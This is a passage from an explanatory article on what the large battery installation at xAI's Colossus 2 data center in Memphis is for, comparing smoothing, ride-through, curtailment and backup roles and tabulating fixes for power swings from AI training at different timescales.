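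### What are Colossus 2's batteries for?

Colossus 2 shows how large these installations have become. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) estimates that they can store about 2.8 gigawatt-hours. Their maximum output would be between 720 megawatts and 1.4 gigawatts, depending on the Megapack model.

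In August, Riley Trettel, a developer for Colossus 2's owner, gave a figure of 3.3 gigawatt-hours to the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that serves the area. *Elon Is Doing It Again*, a SemiAnalysis article (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), reported that by 3 November workers were already installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours, with more to come. The figures may all be accurate for their dates, because the site was growing quickly.

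The Megapacks in the July image could hold about 20,000 times the energy of the one-second, half-gigawatt jump described earlier, so the need to smooth power swings can't account for the battery's size. The table compares four jobs a battery could do at a one-gigawatt site.

| Purpose | What the battery does | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Charges during pauses and discharges between them | 44 kilowatt-hours for a 0.4-second pause that the battery fills at 400 megawatts |
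| Ride-through support | Draws power from the grid in place of computers that have switched to their UPS | 17 megawatt-hours for one minute |
| Curtailment | Runs the site when the utility asks it to use less | 4 gigawatt-hours for four hours |
| Backup | Runs the site during an outage | 24 gigawatt-hours for a day |

Curtailment fits Colossus 2 best. Novaknown reports that the campus must be able to leave TVA's system for up to four hours on request. The batteries counted in July could supply 700 megawatts for four hours, and 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries could supply almost 1.5 gigawatts for the same period. On-site generators could also carry part of the load.

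The campus connected to the TVA grid only at the end of November. In The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026), Musk says the connection will supply nearly a gigawatt. The campus previously ran on its own turbines, so the batteries could have smoothed swings for them before the campus joined the grid. Neither SpaceX nor TVA has published measurements showing whether the batteries did so.

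One battery can serve several purposes, but those purposes can conflict. Suppose a battery rated at 720 megawatts is supplying 700 megawatts during a curtailment. It has only 20 megawatts left for a sudden rise in demand, no matter how much energy it still holds. A battery rated at 1.4 gigawatts would have 700 megawatts to spare. Backup and smoothing also conflict, because the owner wants a full battery for backup, while smoothing requires some room to store excess power when demand drops.

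Tesla avoids some of these conflicts at its factory in Austin, Texas, with two separate installations. A 130-megawatt system backs up a data center, and a 125-megawatt system participates in ERCOT's grid.

Ride-through support addresses the mass disconnections described earlier rather than power swings. When the data center's UPS systems disconnect from the grid after a fault, a Megapack can start charging about 30 milliseconds after the voltage recovers. This brings demand on the grid back to almost its previous level, and the data center doesn't have to change its UPS settings. The battery needs enough empty capacity to keep charging until the computers return to grid power.

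### Matching the fix to the swing

No single device works best at every timescale, so a large training site may need a combination.

| Timescale | Fix | Best evidence | Cost or main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 60 milliseconds | Capacitors in the rack | 30% lower peak in Nvidia's test | Comes with the rack; empty too soon for a normal pause |
| The first few tenths of a second | Synchronous condenser | Well-understood physics; no AI test described here | Constant losses; can release little of its energy |
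| Training steps | Compiler changes | 47% smaller swings at Google | Little hardware cost; about half the swing remains |
| Training steps and other pauses while the job is running | Dummy computation | No visible training pulses at Meta | Up to 3% slower training; $44 million a year per 100 megawatts of average filler |
| Milliseconds to about 30 seconds | EasyRider | Ramp limit held on a 10-kilowatt prototype | 35 cents per watt for parts; unproven at a large site |
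| A second to a few minutes | Flywheel with power electronics | Suitable physics; no AI test described here | Expensive for the energy it stores |
| Seconds to hours | Site battery | At least 70% less variation, according to Tesla | About $300–380 per kilowatt-hour before tax credits; doesn't protect equipment inside the site |
| Continuous supply | Fuel cells with supercapacitors | Fuel cells relieved a generator's shaft in a laboratory test | Cost of a whole power plant |

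Software is a sensible first step at a running site because engineers can deploy it without waiting for equipment. It should not be the only protection at an islanded site, because a crash can stop the filler work when the turbines most need protection, while a battery can keep working.

### Why did new sites install too little?

Several people told Malik that new sites have too little stabilizing equipment, but the article gives no figures for how much they have or need. Battery prices are unlikely to be the main reason for any shortage. At SemiAnalysis' revenue estimate, the $240–300 million battery in the earlier example costs about as much as a one-gigawatt site earns from inference in a day. Opening a week late to wait for the battery would cost about seven times the battery's price in lost revenue.

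Developers are also starting to build before they finish planning. Knuhtsen and colleagues say some of Musk's sites are built so quickly that the company often finds power for them during construction. One building in Memphis took about five months. A developer on that schedule may choose generators before anyone knows how the finished site will behave.

Even careful designers have to guess how a site will draw power. Ardestani and colleagues write that operators plan a site's power 6 to 12 months before they can get the new chips, using limited data from the manufacturer. The training software may change later, which would change the length and depth of each pause. Jensen and colleagues point out that the buyer of a central battery must estimate the site's eventual peak load in advance, whereas rack batteries can arrive with the racks.

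A conventional UPS reserves its battery for outages rather than using it to smooth power swings. But many designers could reasonably have thought the site already had enough batteries, because data centers have used UPS systems for decades and a five-minute battery holds far more energy than a one-second pause requires.

This is worse when one company runs the training and another owns the turbines. Unless the contract limits the swings, the tenant has little reason to slow its training to protect the landlord's turbines, and the landlord may not learn how large the swings are until the first big job starts.
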